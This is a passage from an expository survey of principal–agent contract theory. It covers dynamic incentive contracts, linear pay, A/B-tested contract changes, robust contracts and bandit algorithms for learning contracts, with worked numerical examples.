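where σ² is the variance of a careful customer's claims and λ is a number above 1. For the project, with λ = 1.1, the equivalent rule requires a success rate of 72.7% after 100 rounds, 79.1% after 10,000 and 79.9% after a million.

With no margin, even a careful customer would pay the high premium infinitely often, while a fixed margin would let him be slightly careless forever. The formula avoids both problems because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, a careful customer's average exceeds the shrinking margin only finitely many times, while lasting carelessness eventually pushes the average above it. The parties therefore reach the first best exactly, without the unlimited penalties of Mirrlees's cutoff scheme. But Rubinstein and Yaari assume that the insurer sticks to her announced rule and that both parties care only about their long-run averages, so no finite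 number of bad years affects their payoffs.

The principal might try to prevent coasting by keeping interim results secret. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that secrecy helps only a little when the signals distinguish the relevant actions well enough. The loss relative to the first best then shrinks at the same power of 1 − δ as when everyone sees the results, where δ is the weight the parties put on the next round.

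### Pay that depends on past results

A principal who can commit to a long contract should spread the reward for each success over the agent's current and later pay, as William Rogerson showed in 1985. She does not need separate reviews and penalties.

Suppose that the parties sign a two-round contract, do not discount the second round, and agree that the agent cannot save. After some first-round outcome *i*, the principal could give the agent slightly less utility now and the same amount more in the second round, whatever happens then. This would leave his incentives and total utility unchanged. In the best contract it must also leave her costs unchanged, so

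1/u′(wᵢ) = Σⱼ pⱼ / u′(wᵢⱼ)

where wᵢ is the first wage, wᵢⱼ is the second wage after outcomes *i* and *j*, and pⱼ is the probability of *j* if the agent works. If the second wage did not depend on the first outcome, the right side would be the same for every *i*. The first wage would then be constant too, and the agent would shirk in the first round.

For this agent, 1/u′ is 2√w, so √w in the first round must equal its expected value in the second. The best wages are:

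| First outcome | First wage | Second wage after success | Second wage after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 42.25 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| Failure | 16 | 25 | 0 |

Average pay is 37 in the first round and 41 in the second. The total is 78, compared with 80 for two separate contracts, because a first-round success now raises √w by 2.5 in each round instead of by 5 in the first round alone.

The agreement not to save matters because the agent would like to save after a first success. An extra unit of money then adds 0.077 to his utility if he spends it immediately and 0.093 on average if he keeps it for the second round. Savings would cushion him against a later failure and so weaken his incentive to work.

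With many rounds, writing a wage for every possible history becomes impractical. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that the principal can replace the history with one number, the expected utility that she still owes the agent. Call this promise V. In each round she chooses an action *a*, a wage w(x) and a new promise V′(x) for each outcome *x*, such that

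V = Σₓ p(x | a) · [u(w(x)) + δV′(x)] − c(a)

and the action is the agent's best response to the wages and new promises together. This turns the long contract into a one-round problem that she solves again for each value of V. In the two-round example, the promise starts at 8, then becomes 4.5 after a success or 2 after a failure. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, describes the general pattern as backloading, because good results bring larger payments later as well as now.

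Spreading rewards over more rounds lowers the price of risk further. If √w could take any value, the price over T rounds would total 4 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), or about 12 over ten rounds instead of 40. But √w can't be negative, and even a three-round version of this contract would require a negative value after three failures in a row. The principal must therefore promise more after early failures or stop asking for work. Yuliy Sannikov found in 2008 that, in continuous time, the promise moves up and down with output until it reaches a low or high limit, when the agent retires on constant pay. The principal has nothing left to take away at the low limit, and at the high limit the agent is so well off that paying him to work costs more than the work is worth.

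In 1990, Drew Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom gave conditions under which a series of short contracts can do as well as one long contract. The agent must be able to save and borrow on the same terms as the principal, and the parties must be able to base pay on all public information. Whenever they sign a new contract, both must know the agent's preferences and what his future actions can produce. It must also never be possible to make both better off by promising the agent more. His bank balance can then carry the effect of past results forward, so the next contract doesn't have to reward or penalize him for them.

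These conditions fail if early effort affects later results, because then only the agent knows the later odds. Hopenhayn and Jarque study an extreme case in which one hidden action at the start affects every later outcome. In any period, the principal should then pay more after a history that is stronger evidence of the right action. With the project's probabilities, each success halves the ratio of the history's likelihood if the agent shirked to its likelihood if the agent worked, and each failure triples it. The second result therefore brings the ratio to 0.25 or 1.5 if the first was a success, and to 1.5 or 9 if the first was a failure. Pay therefore varies more after a bad history, whereas in the two-round contract above it varies more after a good one.

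### Linear pay for an agent who can see his progress

An agent who watches his results can exploit a quota. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target who moves sales into the next month when she has already met the target or is too far from it to reach it. Georgiadis cites studies by Paul Oyer and Ian Larkin which found that salespeople timed sales this way. Another study found that mortgage officers close to their quota at the end of the month approved marginal applications, which had higher delinquency rates.

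*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives conditions under which the best contract is linear. The agent chooses his effort in each round after seeing all earlier outcomes, and receives one payment at the end. His effort costs him money, and he has exponential utility, so money he has already earned doesn't change his attitude to further risk.

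Suppose that working on the project costs 10, the agent can get nothing elsewhere, and his utility from net earnings *y* is −e^(−0.02y). The best contract follows by working backwards:

1. In the last round, the cheapest way to motivate work is to add 15.9 to his pay for a success and deduct 8.3 for a failure. His earlier results don't affect these amounts.
2. In the round before, the outcome therefore has no effect on the incentives he will face next. The principal has the same problem again, and the same two amounts solve it.
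3. This argument applies to every earlier round. After N successes in T rounds, total pay is 15.9N − 8.3(T − N), or 24.2N − 8.3T.

Pay depends only on the number of successes, not on their order. With more kinds of outcome, the principal keeps a count for each kind and pays a fixed amount for each outcome of that kind. Since the reward for another success never changes, the agent has no reason to coast or give up.

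In this model, repetition does not reduce the extra pay the agent needs for bearing risk. Average pay is about 11 per round, 1 more than the cost of work, however many rounds there are. This agent bears the accumulated risk in his final payment, whereas the patient agent in Radner's model can treat good and bad rounds as averaging out.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also let the agent control the average rate at which output grows while small random shocks arrive continuously. If he keeps his effort constant, final output is normally distributed, as in Mirrlees's example. The cutoff scheme works in that example because the agent chooses the mean only once. If he can watch output and adjust his effort, linear pay is best, and the principal can calculate the share with the earlier one-round formula. The argument depends on exponential utility, since otherwise each success would change how much risk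 the agent was willing to take next.

### Contracts as hypothesis tests

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the statistical view of contracts to systems that change over time, such as a power grid. A linear time-invariant (LTI) system follows a fixed linear rule from one step to the next, plus noise. The agent chooses between a high-effort and a low-effort way of controlling it. The principal sees noisy measurements for T steps and then makes one of two payments.

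She has to decide which paths of measurements earn the higher payment. The best rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which pays more if the path is at least κ times as likely under high effort as under low effort. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, no other test that passes a high-effort agent equally often passes a low-effort agent less often. If the lower payment is zero, the higher one must give the agent a utility of

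(extra cost of high effort) / (β − α)

multiplied by a factor for the delay. Here β and α are the chances of passing with high and low effort. This is the earlier bonus formula, c/(p₁ − p₀), with passing the test in place of success. The principal then has to choose only the threshold and the length of the test, which a computer can do with two line searches.

In one simulation, a grid operator pays a generator to stabilise the frequency. In the other, a health insurer pays a woman to walk about 7,150 steps a day instead of 4,550, but observes only her weekly weight.

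| | Power grid | Weight programme |
|---|---|---|
| Best length of test | 1.8 seconds | 80 weeks |
| Payment for passing | $31.65 | $217.02 |
| Rise in chance of passing from high effort | 2 percentage points | 51 percentage points |

The last row follows from the payment formula. A longer test separates the two kinds of effort better, but Jeong and colleagues assume that the agent discounts the future more heavily than the principal, so delaying payment is expensive for the principal. In the weight programme, waiting 80 weeks to pay almost doubles the cost of a given incentive.

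The model assumes that the agent cannot change controllers during the test. This assumption is more plausible for a 1.8-second test than for an 80-week one. Over 80 weeks, someone who weighs herself every week could ease off or give up, as a salesperson does with a quota.

### Evidence about actions and evidence about responses

Under all these contracts, the principal judges what the agent did from outcomes, and has to know in advance what the agent would produce if he worked and if he shirked. A long record of outcomes may make the principal almost certain that the agent worked under the current contract, but it does not show what he would do under a different one.

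Suppose the principal has paid the original agent 49 for success and 4 for failure a million times, and he has succeeded 80% of the time. She can be sure he usually worked. But an agent who loses only 1 by working, instead of 2, would have produced the same record. She could employ that agent for 30.25 after a success and 9 after a failure, or 26 on average instead of 40. The original agent would shirk at those wages. She could not learn which of the two she had hired from more rounds at 49 and 4, so she would have to try different wages.

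## Estimating the agent's response from one experiment

A principal who has always used one contract can learn how agents respond to pay by running what firms call an A/B test. She divides the agents at random into two groups, keeps one group on the old contract and puts the other on a new one. *A/B Contracts* (Georgiadis and Powell, 2022) shows how much she can learn from a single test.

### Changing a piece rate

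Their first example is a company that hires teenagers to sell sets of kitchen knives door to door. The company earns a margin *m* on each set before paying the seller, pays a piece rate α per set, and sells *a* sets per seller on average. Its expected profit per seller is (m − α)a. A small rise in the piece rate changes this by

dΠ = (m − α) · da − a · dα

The first term is the profit on extra sales, and the second is the cost of paying more for sets that the teenagers would have sold anyway. The company knows *m*, α and *a*. It doesn't know da, the response of sales, and can't infer it from past sales at a single rate.

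Suppose the margin is 50, the rate is 10, and a seller averages 0.8 sets a day. Raising the rate to 11 costs 0.80 a day on existing sales, and each extra set brings in 40, so the rise is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.02 sets a day. If the company tries it on half its sellers and they average 0.84, the rise is worth about 40 × 0.04 − 0.80 = 0.80 per seller per day. The company doesn't need to know how tiring the work is or how effort affects the chance of a sale.

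### From one change to every small change

The company can also predict how the agent would respond to other changes to the contract, such as a bonus for a second sale, without trying them.

An agent raises his effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain. Georgiadis and Powell call this gain his marginal incentive:

I = Σₓ f_a(x | a) · u(w(x)) = cov(u(w), f_a/f)

The sum is the left side of Holmstrom's incentive condition. It equals the covariance because the probabilities add up to one at every effort level, so f_a adds up to zero. Incentives are therefore strong when the agent's utility from pay is high after outcomes that indicate effort. Effort is measured here by the average output it produces.

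A small change in the contract affects the agent's effort only through its effect on *I*. If a bonus and a higher piece rate raise *I* by the same amount, they raise effort by the same amount too. One test is therefore enough:

1. Take the difference between the output distributions under the two contracts and divide it by the difference in average output. This gives an estimate of f_a.
2. Use f_a to calculate how much the test contract changed *I*. Dividing the change in average output by this gives da/dI.
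3. For any other small change, calculate its effect on *I* and multiply by da/dI.

Economists call the results of such a test a sufficient statistic, because the principal needs no other information about the agent's costs or abilities to choose the best small change. Suppose the knife company's test gave these results:

| Sets sold in a day | Rate of 10 | Rate of 11 | f_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38% | −0.5 |
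| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 0.5 |

If the sellers are risk neutral, the extra 1 per set raises *I* by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Sales rose by 0.04 sets a day, so da/dI is 0.04. A bonus of 2 for a second sale would also raise *I* by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so it would add the same 0.04 sets a day. But sellers reach a second sale on only one day in five, so the bonus would cost just 0.40 a day on existing sales. It would therefore add about 1.20 to daily profit, compared with 0.80 from the extra 1 per set. The company can calculate this without having paid a bonus.

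Georgiadis and Powell look for the most profitable small change to the existing contract that leaves the agent no worse off. The principal can check that the agent is no worse off without knowing the agent's cost of effort, because an agent who has already chosen his best effort neither gains nor loses from adjusting it slightly. The best change moves pay towards outcomes that indicate effort and outcomes after which the agent values money most, as in Holmstrom's formula. If the existing contract already satisfies that formula, no small change of this kind raises profit.

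The argument assumes that the first-order approach is valid, that the principal knows how the agent values money, and that data are unlimited. The knife company would need about 5,500 days of sales in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 at the 5% significance level. If it raised the rate by 10 instead of 1, and the effect were ten times as large, about 55 days would be enough. The effects of large changes are much easier to measure, but predicting them takes further assumptions.

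### Two assumptions for large changes

The first assumption is that the probability of each outcome is linear in effort, so f(x | a) = g(x) + a · h(x). Then f_a is the same at every level of effort, and the principal can calculate *I* for any contract. This assumption also guarantees the first-order approach is valid.

The second is that the agent's effort costs are isoelastic, which means that a given percentage rise in *I* always produces the same percentage rise in effort:

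ln a = β + ε · ln I

Two contracts give two points on this line, which determine β and the elasticity ε. The principal can then predict effort under any contract and use Grossman and Hart's procedure to find the best one.

### Tests on a typing task

Georgiadis and Powell tested the method on data from an experiment that Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published in 2018. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received $1, and most could earn extra. Between 530 and 570 people worked under each contract, and each person took part once.

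| Extra pay | Average points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 |

A simple version of the calculation treats the workers as risk neutral. Raising the piece rate tenfold, from 1 cent per 1,000 points to 1 cent per 100, raised the average score by 7.8%. With isoelastic costs, another tenfold rise should add another 7.8%, for an average score of 2,186. The actual average was 2,175.

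In the full exercise, Georgiadis and Powell allowed for moderate risk aversion. They used each pair of contracts of the same kind, either two piece rates or two bonuses, to predict the scores under the other paid contracts. The average error was 0.66% when they used two piece rates to predict a third, and 2.28% when they used piece rates to predict bonuses or the reverse. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.94. Scores differed by 6.40% on average between contracts, which is about the error that would result from assuming that a new contract would produce the same score as an old one.

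Predictions were worse when the test paired a piece rate with a bonus, and errors reached 10.7%. People could see their running score, and under the bonus contracts many stopped soon after reaching 2,000. The highest piece rate and the larger bonus therefore produced almost the same average but very different distributions. The estimate of f_a divides the difference in distributions by the difference in averages, so it is unreliable when the averages are nearly equal.

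Georgiadis and Powell also calculated how much profit a principal could gain from one test. They fitted a benchmark model to all seven contracts, then used it to find the best possible contract and to evaluate the contracts a principal would have designed from a single test. On average, the single-test contracts achieved about 68% of the available gain. About two-fifths of the shortfall came from aiming for too little effort, and the rest from paying too much for it. Nobody offered the new contracts to workers, so the 68% figure depends on the benchmark model correctly predicting how they would have responded.

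The new contracts were also supposed to leave workers no worse off. According to Georgiadis and Powell's online appendix, they made workers better off in 31 of 42 cases, and the largest loss was about 3% of utility. The principal's assumption about risk mattered more when Georgiadis and Powell multiplied all the stakes by 100. A principal who treated risk-averse workers as nearly risk neutral then concentrated their pay on a few outcomes, which usually left the workers worse off. Georgiadis and Powell therefore advise a principal who is unsure how risk averse workers are to assume at least moderate risk aversion.

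### A second task, and work done for nothing

In a second experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, people recorded occupations from Second World War enrolment cards. After finishing 40 cards for $1, they could do up to 20 more. Those offered nothing for the extra cards did 8.6 of them on average, and those offered 5 cents a card did 17.4.

Pay made a much larger difference in this task. The number of extra cards differed by 31.93% on average between piece rates, and predictions based on two of those rates were off by 5.14% on average. Contracts designed from one test achieved about 75% of the available gain, again according to a benchmark model.

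The basic formula predicts that people paid nothing extra will do nothing extra, which was clearly wrong here. Georgiadis and Powell corrected this by adding a constant to *I* to represent other motives, such as interest in the task. Estimating the constant requires a third contract. Using the unpaid group as the third contract reduced the average error from 5.14% to 2.31%. In the typing task, the same correction made almost no difference.

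The principal also needs more tests when the agent divides his effort between several tasks, because the principal has to learn how the tasks compete. With *M* kinds of effort, small changes require at least (M + 1)/2 test contracts, rounded up, and the principal must be able to infer each kind of effort from the results. Zuo's *Learning under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* uses two standard statistical methods to estimate a good contract for an agent with several tasks.

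### When the response is a jump

The method fails for the original risk-neutral agent, who works only for a bonus of at least 25 on a project worth 100. If the principal tests bonuses of 5 and 10, the success rate is 40% under both. By the piece-rate formula, each unit of bonus costs her 0.40 and gains her nothing, so she should stop paying a bonus. The formula is correct for small changes, and cutting the bonus from 10 to zero raises her profit from 36 to 40, but a bonus of 25 would double the success rate and earn her 60.

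Testing one bonus on each side of the jump is misleading in another way. Suppose she tries bonuses of 20 and 30 and sees success rates of 40% and 80%. The isoelastic formula gives an elasticity of about 1.7. It predicts a success rate of only 59% at a bonus of 25, and 100% at a bonus of 34. She would raise the bonus to 34 and expect to keep 66, but the success rate would stay at 80%, so she would keep 53.

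Averaging over many agents can hide such jumps. In the card experiment, between 85% and 90% of people did either none of the extra cards or all 20, yet the average rose steadily with pay, probably because people needed different amounts of money to carry on. A company with thousands of workers can reasonably treat their average response as smooth, but a principal with one agent can't assume that agent's response is smooth.

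Differences among workers barely affect the accuracy of the predictions if the principal cares only about averages. Georgiadis and Powell prove that, under the two assumptions for large changes, the predictions remain exact when workers differ but all have the same elasticity. In simulations with different elasticities, the error stayed below 0.2%.

### A response that faded

The typing experiment lasted ten minutes, so it can't show whether people would respond to a contract the same way after months. In *Anatomy of a Contract Change*, Jayaraman, Ray and de Véricourt (2014) followed about 2,000 tea pluckers on an Indian plantation for four months after their pay changed.

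In September 2008, a rise in the legal minimum wage led the plantation to increase its fixed daily wage from about 78 to 104 rupees. To limit the cost, it weakened the incentives. Workers no longer lost pay for picking less than a minimum amount, and they had to pick slightly more to qualify for each piece rate. Standard theory predicts that output would fall or stay the same.

Instead, output rose by 83%, from 30 kg per worker per day in the last week of August to 55 kg in September. Part of this increase was seasonal. Jayaraman and colleagues estimated the rise at 20% to 40% after allowing for rain, the choice of fields and the use of shears, and comparing the plantation with its own previous year and with another plantation.

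They considered several conventional explanations for the rise. Permanent workers, whom the plantation could not legally dismiss, responded almost twice as strongly as temporary ones, so fear of dismissal can't account for it. Workers also hadn't left leaves on the bushes to pick later, since shoots become useless unless picked within about a week. Closer supervision could explain about a quarter of the increase, assuming supervisors pressured only people who picked less than the minimum. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the rest to a "behavioral" response, possibly gratitude for the higher wage, though their data can't identify the motive.

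The increase lasted into the second month and then faded. By the end of the fourth month, output was back to its level before the change, and a standard model of incentives fitted only to data from before September predicted it well.

The plantation changed everyone's contract at once, so this was not an A/B test. But if its managers had used the first month's data to estimate da/dI, they would have concluded that weaker incentives increase effort. A fair trial of a contract may therefore have to last for months. In a long trial, however, workers may resent colleagues on a better contract, or hold back effort if they realise the results will determine their future pay. Georgiadis and Powell suggest giving whole teams the same contract to avoid resentment.

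### What past contracts reveal without a smooth response

A principal can also draw conclusions from past contracts by assuming only that the agent chose the best action available to him under each one. This reasoning, which economists call revealed preference, requires no assumption about the shape of the agent's response.

In the running example, a principal who has tried bonuses of 10 and 40 knows that the agent starts to work at some bonus between the two. Working raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so working must cost him between 4 and 16 more than shirking.

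In *Robust Contracts*, Antic and Georgiadis (2022) ask which contract then guarantees the principal the highest payoff, whatever the agent's costs and other available actions. Like Carroll, they assume that both parties are risk neutral, but their principal doesn't know what any productive action costs. If she has data on only one contract, she should keep that contract, because paying more might buy the same work at a higher price, and paying less might lead the agent to stop working.

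Testing a second contract doesn't help if both are linear, because the more profitable of the two still has the best guarantee. In the example, the principal should keep the bonus of 40, because even a bonus of 39 might be too small to make the agent work.

Two nonlinear contracts can justify a third. Burkett and Rosenthal (2024), in *Data-Driven Contract Design*, give this example:

| Output | Contract 1: pay | Contract 1: chance | Contract 2: pay | Contract 2: chance | New contract: pay |
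|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| 30 | 4 | 50% | 20 | 0% | 22 |
| 60 | 56 | 50% | 20 | 25% | 28 |
| **Principal keeps** | 15 | | 10 | | At least 16 |

The agent is more productive under contract 1, but his pay is high. The productive action earned him 30, and the other action would have earned him 14, so being productive costs him at most 16 more. Under contract 2, he chose the less productive action, which earned him 5 on average, although the productive one would have earned him 20 on average, so being productive costs him at least 15 more. The principal therefore knows that the extra cost is between 15 and 16.

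The new contract adds one-fifth of the principal's remaining profit to each payment in contract 2. It pays the agent 25 on average for the productive action and 7 for the other. This difference of 18 is more than enough to make him choose the productive action, and the principal then keeps 20. If he has other actions she has never seen, she keeps at least 16, because his extra pay rises with her profit.

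Such cases may be rare in practice. Antic and Georgiadis applied their method to the same seven typing contracts that Georgiadis and Powell used. They tried all 127 possible sets of known contracts, varying the value of a point, and never found a new contract with a better guarantee than the best existing one. The 68% gain in the earlier exercise therefore depended on assumptions about how people respond as well as on the data.

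In both of these studies, the principal must rely on the contracts she happened to use in the past. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022), she can instead choose which contracts to try on earlier agents before settling on a final one.

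## Learning the best contract with no assumptions about the agent

A principal who can choose which contract to try each round can search for a nearly optimal one by trial and error, without relying on past data or assuming that the agent responds smoothly to pay. In the worst case, the time this takes depends mainly on how many outcomes the contract distinguishes.

In each round, she posts a contract *w*, which pays w_j after outcome *j*. A new agent, whose costs and abilities she does not know, takes his best response, and she sees only the outcome. The response function P(w) lists the outcome probabilities under contract *w*, averaged over the agents who might arrive. If *v* lists the values of the outcomes, the principal's average profit is

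u(w) = Σⱼ Pⱼ(w) · (vⱼ − wⱼ) = P(w) · (v − w)

where the last expression is a dot product. She knows *v*, the number of outcomes *m* and the number of rounds T, but not P. Everyone is risk neutral, and we can choose units so that values and payments lie between 0 and 1.

Her regret after T rounds is T times the highest possible u(w), minus the total expected profit from the contracts she posts. In the original example, where success is worth 100, the best contract is a bonus of 25, which earns 60. A bonus of 20 earns 32, so each round at 20 adds 28 to her regret, while each round at 30 adds 4. If regret grows more slowly than T, her average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

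### Bandit algorithms

Computer scientists treat learning the best contract as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Playing an unfamiliar machine gives the gambler information, but it may pay less than a familiar one would have.

A standard algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), picks the option with the highest score. The score is the option's average reward so far plus a margin for error, such as √(2 log T / n) after *n* tries. An option can score highest only if its average reward is high or the algorithm has rarely tried it. Each try shrinks the margin, so a poor option soon stops scoring highest. With K options, regret is at most about √(KT), ignoring logarithms.

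A principal can use UCB by treating each contract as an option, but there are infinitely many contracts, so she has to pick a grid. Suppose she considers bonuses of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, which earn her 40, 36, 32, 56 and 48. UCB will settle on 30, and she will lose 4 in every round because the best bonus, 25, is not on the grid. A finer grid contains a better bonus but takes longer to search.

If profit changed by at most ε between neighbouring points, a principal using a grid with steps of ε would lose about Tε by missing the best bonus and √(T/ε) by searching. These losses are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). With *d* payments to choose, the grid has (1/ε)^d points, and the same calculation gives T^((d+1)/(d+2)). Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the uniform grid to Robert Kleinberg's work in 2004. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal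 (2008), in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*, showed that no algorithm has a better exponent in the worst case. Their "zooming" algorithm does better on easier problems because it refines the grid only where rewards look high.

### Why nearby contracts can earn very different profits

These results require rewards to change gradually, but in the example the principal's profit jumps from 30 to 60 at a bonus of 25. The principal would learn almost nothing about the profit at 25 from trying a bonus of 24.90, however many times it did so.

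When the principal chooses only a bonus for success, she can avoid the jump by rounding the bonus up, since paying slightly too much costs her little. Dütting and colleagues call this a "safe" direction, and every linear contract has one.

With three or more outcomes, paying too much can be as harmful as paying too little. In the earlier case with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, the best contract pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise, which earns the principal 3.5. The agent is then indifferent between the action that costs 2 and the one that costs 1. If she adds 0.01 to the payment for the middle outcome, he switches to the cheaper action, which produces that outcome more often, and her profit drops to about 2.5, whereas adding 0.01 to the payment for the best outcome lowers her profit by less than 0.01.

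### A grid that adapts to the results

*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) was the first paper to study this learning problem as a bandit problem over whole contracts. Its setting is online platforms where a requester pays workers according to the quality of their work. Its algorithm, AgnosticZooming, also refines its grid where profits look high, but does not require advance information about how similar two contracts are.

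Ho and colleagues describe a contract by its increments, the extra pay for each step up in quality. The algorithm divides the space of increments into cells and posts only two contracts from each cell, one with the lowest increments and one with the highest. They assume that for any two effort levels, one is at least as likely as the other to reach every quality threshold. Under this assumption, the average value of the work and the average payment both rise with the increments. The profit from any contract in the cell is therefore at most the highest value minus the lowest payment, and at least the lowest value minus the highest payment. The difference between these limits is the cell's "virtual width".

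In the original example, the average value rises from 40 to 80 across the cell of bonuses from 20 to 30, and the average payment rises from 8 to 24. Profit in this cell must therefore lie between 40 − 24 = 16 and 80 − 8 = 72, so the virtual width is 56. In the cell from 30 to 40, the value stays at 80 and the payment rises from 24 to 32, so the width is only 8. The algorithm estimates these widths from observed outcomes and splits a cell once its estimated width is clearly larger than the sampling error. It therefore searches more finely around a bonus of 25 than around 35.

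Regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithms, where *d* measures how quickly the number of wide cells containing nearly optimal contracts grows as the algorithm looks more closely. In one of the paper's examples, workers choose between high and low effort, and the requester does not know that paying for low-quality work is pointless. If the chance of high-quality work changes gradually with the bonus and profit has a rounded peak, then *d* is 1/2 and regret is of order T^(3/5). A uniform grid can do no better than T^(3/4) here. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per round over a million rounds would be 0.004 with the adaptive grid and 0.03 with the uniform one.

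The proof holds even if workers are not perfectly rational, as long as raising the increment for a quality level makes them more likely to reach it. A more serious limitation is that Ho and colleagues compare the algorithm only with a chosen list of candidate contracts, such as those that pay in whole cents. Except in simple cases, they could not say how much better the best possible contract might be than the best one on the list.

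### Directions in which profit cannot suddenly fall

*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2023) filled that gap without assuming anything about how effort affects quality. Its argument uses a fact about best responses that holds for any agent.

Suppose an agent chooses an action with outcome probabilities *p* and cost *c* under contract *w*, and one with probabilities p′ and cost c′ under contract w′. Each action is a best response to its own contract, so

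p · w − c ≥ p′ · w − c′

p′ · w′ − c′ ≥ p · w′ − c

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (p′ − p) · (w′ − w) ≥ 0. Averaging over the agents who might arrive gives

(P(w′) − P(w)) · (w′ − w) ≥ 0

By the monotonicity lemma, when a contract changes, probability can only shift on balance towards the outcomes whose pay has risen most, though the shift may be sudden.

Now suppose the principal gives the agent a small fraction α of whatever she would have kept after each outcome, so the new contract is w′ = w + α(v − w). By the lemma, P(w′) · (v − w) is at least P(w) · (v − w), which is her original profit u(w). Her new profit is (1 − α) · P(w′) · (v − w), so it is at least (1 − α) · u(w). Moving a contract towards v this way therefore costs her at most a fraction α of her profit, however the agent reacts.

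In the case with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, moving 1% of the way from the best contract to *v* changes the payments from 0, 0 and 3 to 0, 0.01 and 3.04. The agent now strictly prefers the costlier action, and the principal keeps 3.465. He switches to the cheaper action only if she mistakenly pays over 0.03 extra for the middle outcome. Moving 10% of the way increases this margin for error to 0.3 but costs her 0.35.

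To lose only about ε, a principal must therefore take a step of about ε, and her direction can be off by only about ε². So Zhu and colleagues choose about (1/ε²)^(m−1) directions from *v*, enough to pass within an angle of ε² of every possible contract, and place contracts at steps of about ε along each. UCB then has to search about (1/ε)^(2m−1) contracts. Balancing the two kinds of loss gives regret of order T^(1−1/(2m+1)), up to logarithms and a factor of √m.

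The linear contracts all lie on one line through *v*, so the search needs only one direction. This leaves only 1/ε contracts to search, and regret against the best linear contract is of order T^(2/3) for any number of outcomes. Zhu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this exponent, even if all agents are identical.

### A change of coordinates that removes the jumps

*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) shows that, for general contracts and any fixed number of outcomes *m* ≥ 2, the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With one outcome, the principal should pay nothing, so there is nothing to learn.

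They first drop one dimension. Adding the same amount to every payment does not change which action the agent prefers, so only the m − 1 differences between payments affect his choice. The principal can therefore restrict her search to contracts whose lowest payment is zero. However, an indifferent agent might break the tie differently when all payments fall together. Ai and colleagues therefore also move the contract a tiny distance towards the outcome values, which by the monotonicity lemma costs the principal at most a tiny amount.

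Let *x* be the list of payments for the first m − 1 outcomes, each measured relative to the payment for the last one, and let Q(x) be the probabilities of those outcomes. The monotonicity lemma still holds, so (Q(x) − Q(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for any two lists *x* and *y*. The next step is to label each contract by

z = x + Q(x)

which Ai and colleagues call its Minty coordinate, after the mathematician George Minty. In the original example, *x* is the bonus divided by 100 and Q is the chance of success:

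| Bonus | x | Q(x) | z | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 24.90 | 0.249 | 0.4 | 0.649 | 30.04 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 60 |
| 26 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 1.06 | 59.20 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 48 |

The bonuses 24.90 and 25 are almost the same, but their values of *z* are 0.4 apart because the agent responds to them so differently. To see that this works in general, write out the squared distance between two labels:

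|z(x) − z(y)|² = |x − y|² + |Q(x) − Q(y)|² + 2(Q(x) − Q(y)) · (x − y)

By the lemma, the last term is never negative, so two contracts with nearby labels must have similar payments and similar outcome probabilities. Profit depends only on those two things and changes gradually with each, so it also changes gradually with *z*. The jump in profit now occurs across a gap in the labels, because no contract has a label between 0.65 and 1.05.

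### Searching without knowing the response

The principal cannot look up the contract with a given label, because she does not know Q. Ai and colleagues' algorithm instead lays a grid over all the values that *z* could take and runs a separate search for each grid point. Each search starts by paying nothing. After its *n*-th round, it changes the payment differences by

−(x + X − z) / (n + 1)

where X records which outcome occurred, with a 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others. If the result falls outside the permitted range of payments, the search moves to the nearest permitted point.

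When the only outcomes are success and failure, this rule keeps *x* close to *z* minus the success rate so far. In the search for z = 1.10, the agent succeeds 40% of the time while he shirks, which pushes the bonus up towards 70. Once the bonus passes 25, he starts to work and the success rate rises towards 80%, so the bonus settles near 30.

The method also works for a grid point in the gap. No contract has the label 1.04, so the search for 1.04 keeps the bonus close to 25, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. In the long run, the average success rate must be about 1.04 − 0.25 = 79%. The agent therefore works in 97.5% of rounds, and the principal earns 59.25 on average, close to the 60 she would earn at 1.05.

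A version of UCB selects which search to run in each round, while the others pause. Its margin for error is wider than usual because a search earns less at first, before its payments have settled. With grid steps of ε there are about (1/ε)^(m−1) searches, so regret is about Tε + √(T/ε^(m−1)). The two terms are equal when ε = T^(−1/(m+1)), which gives regret of about T^(m/(m+1)).

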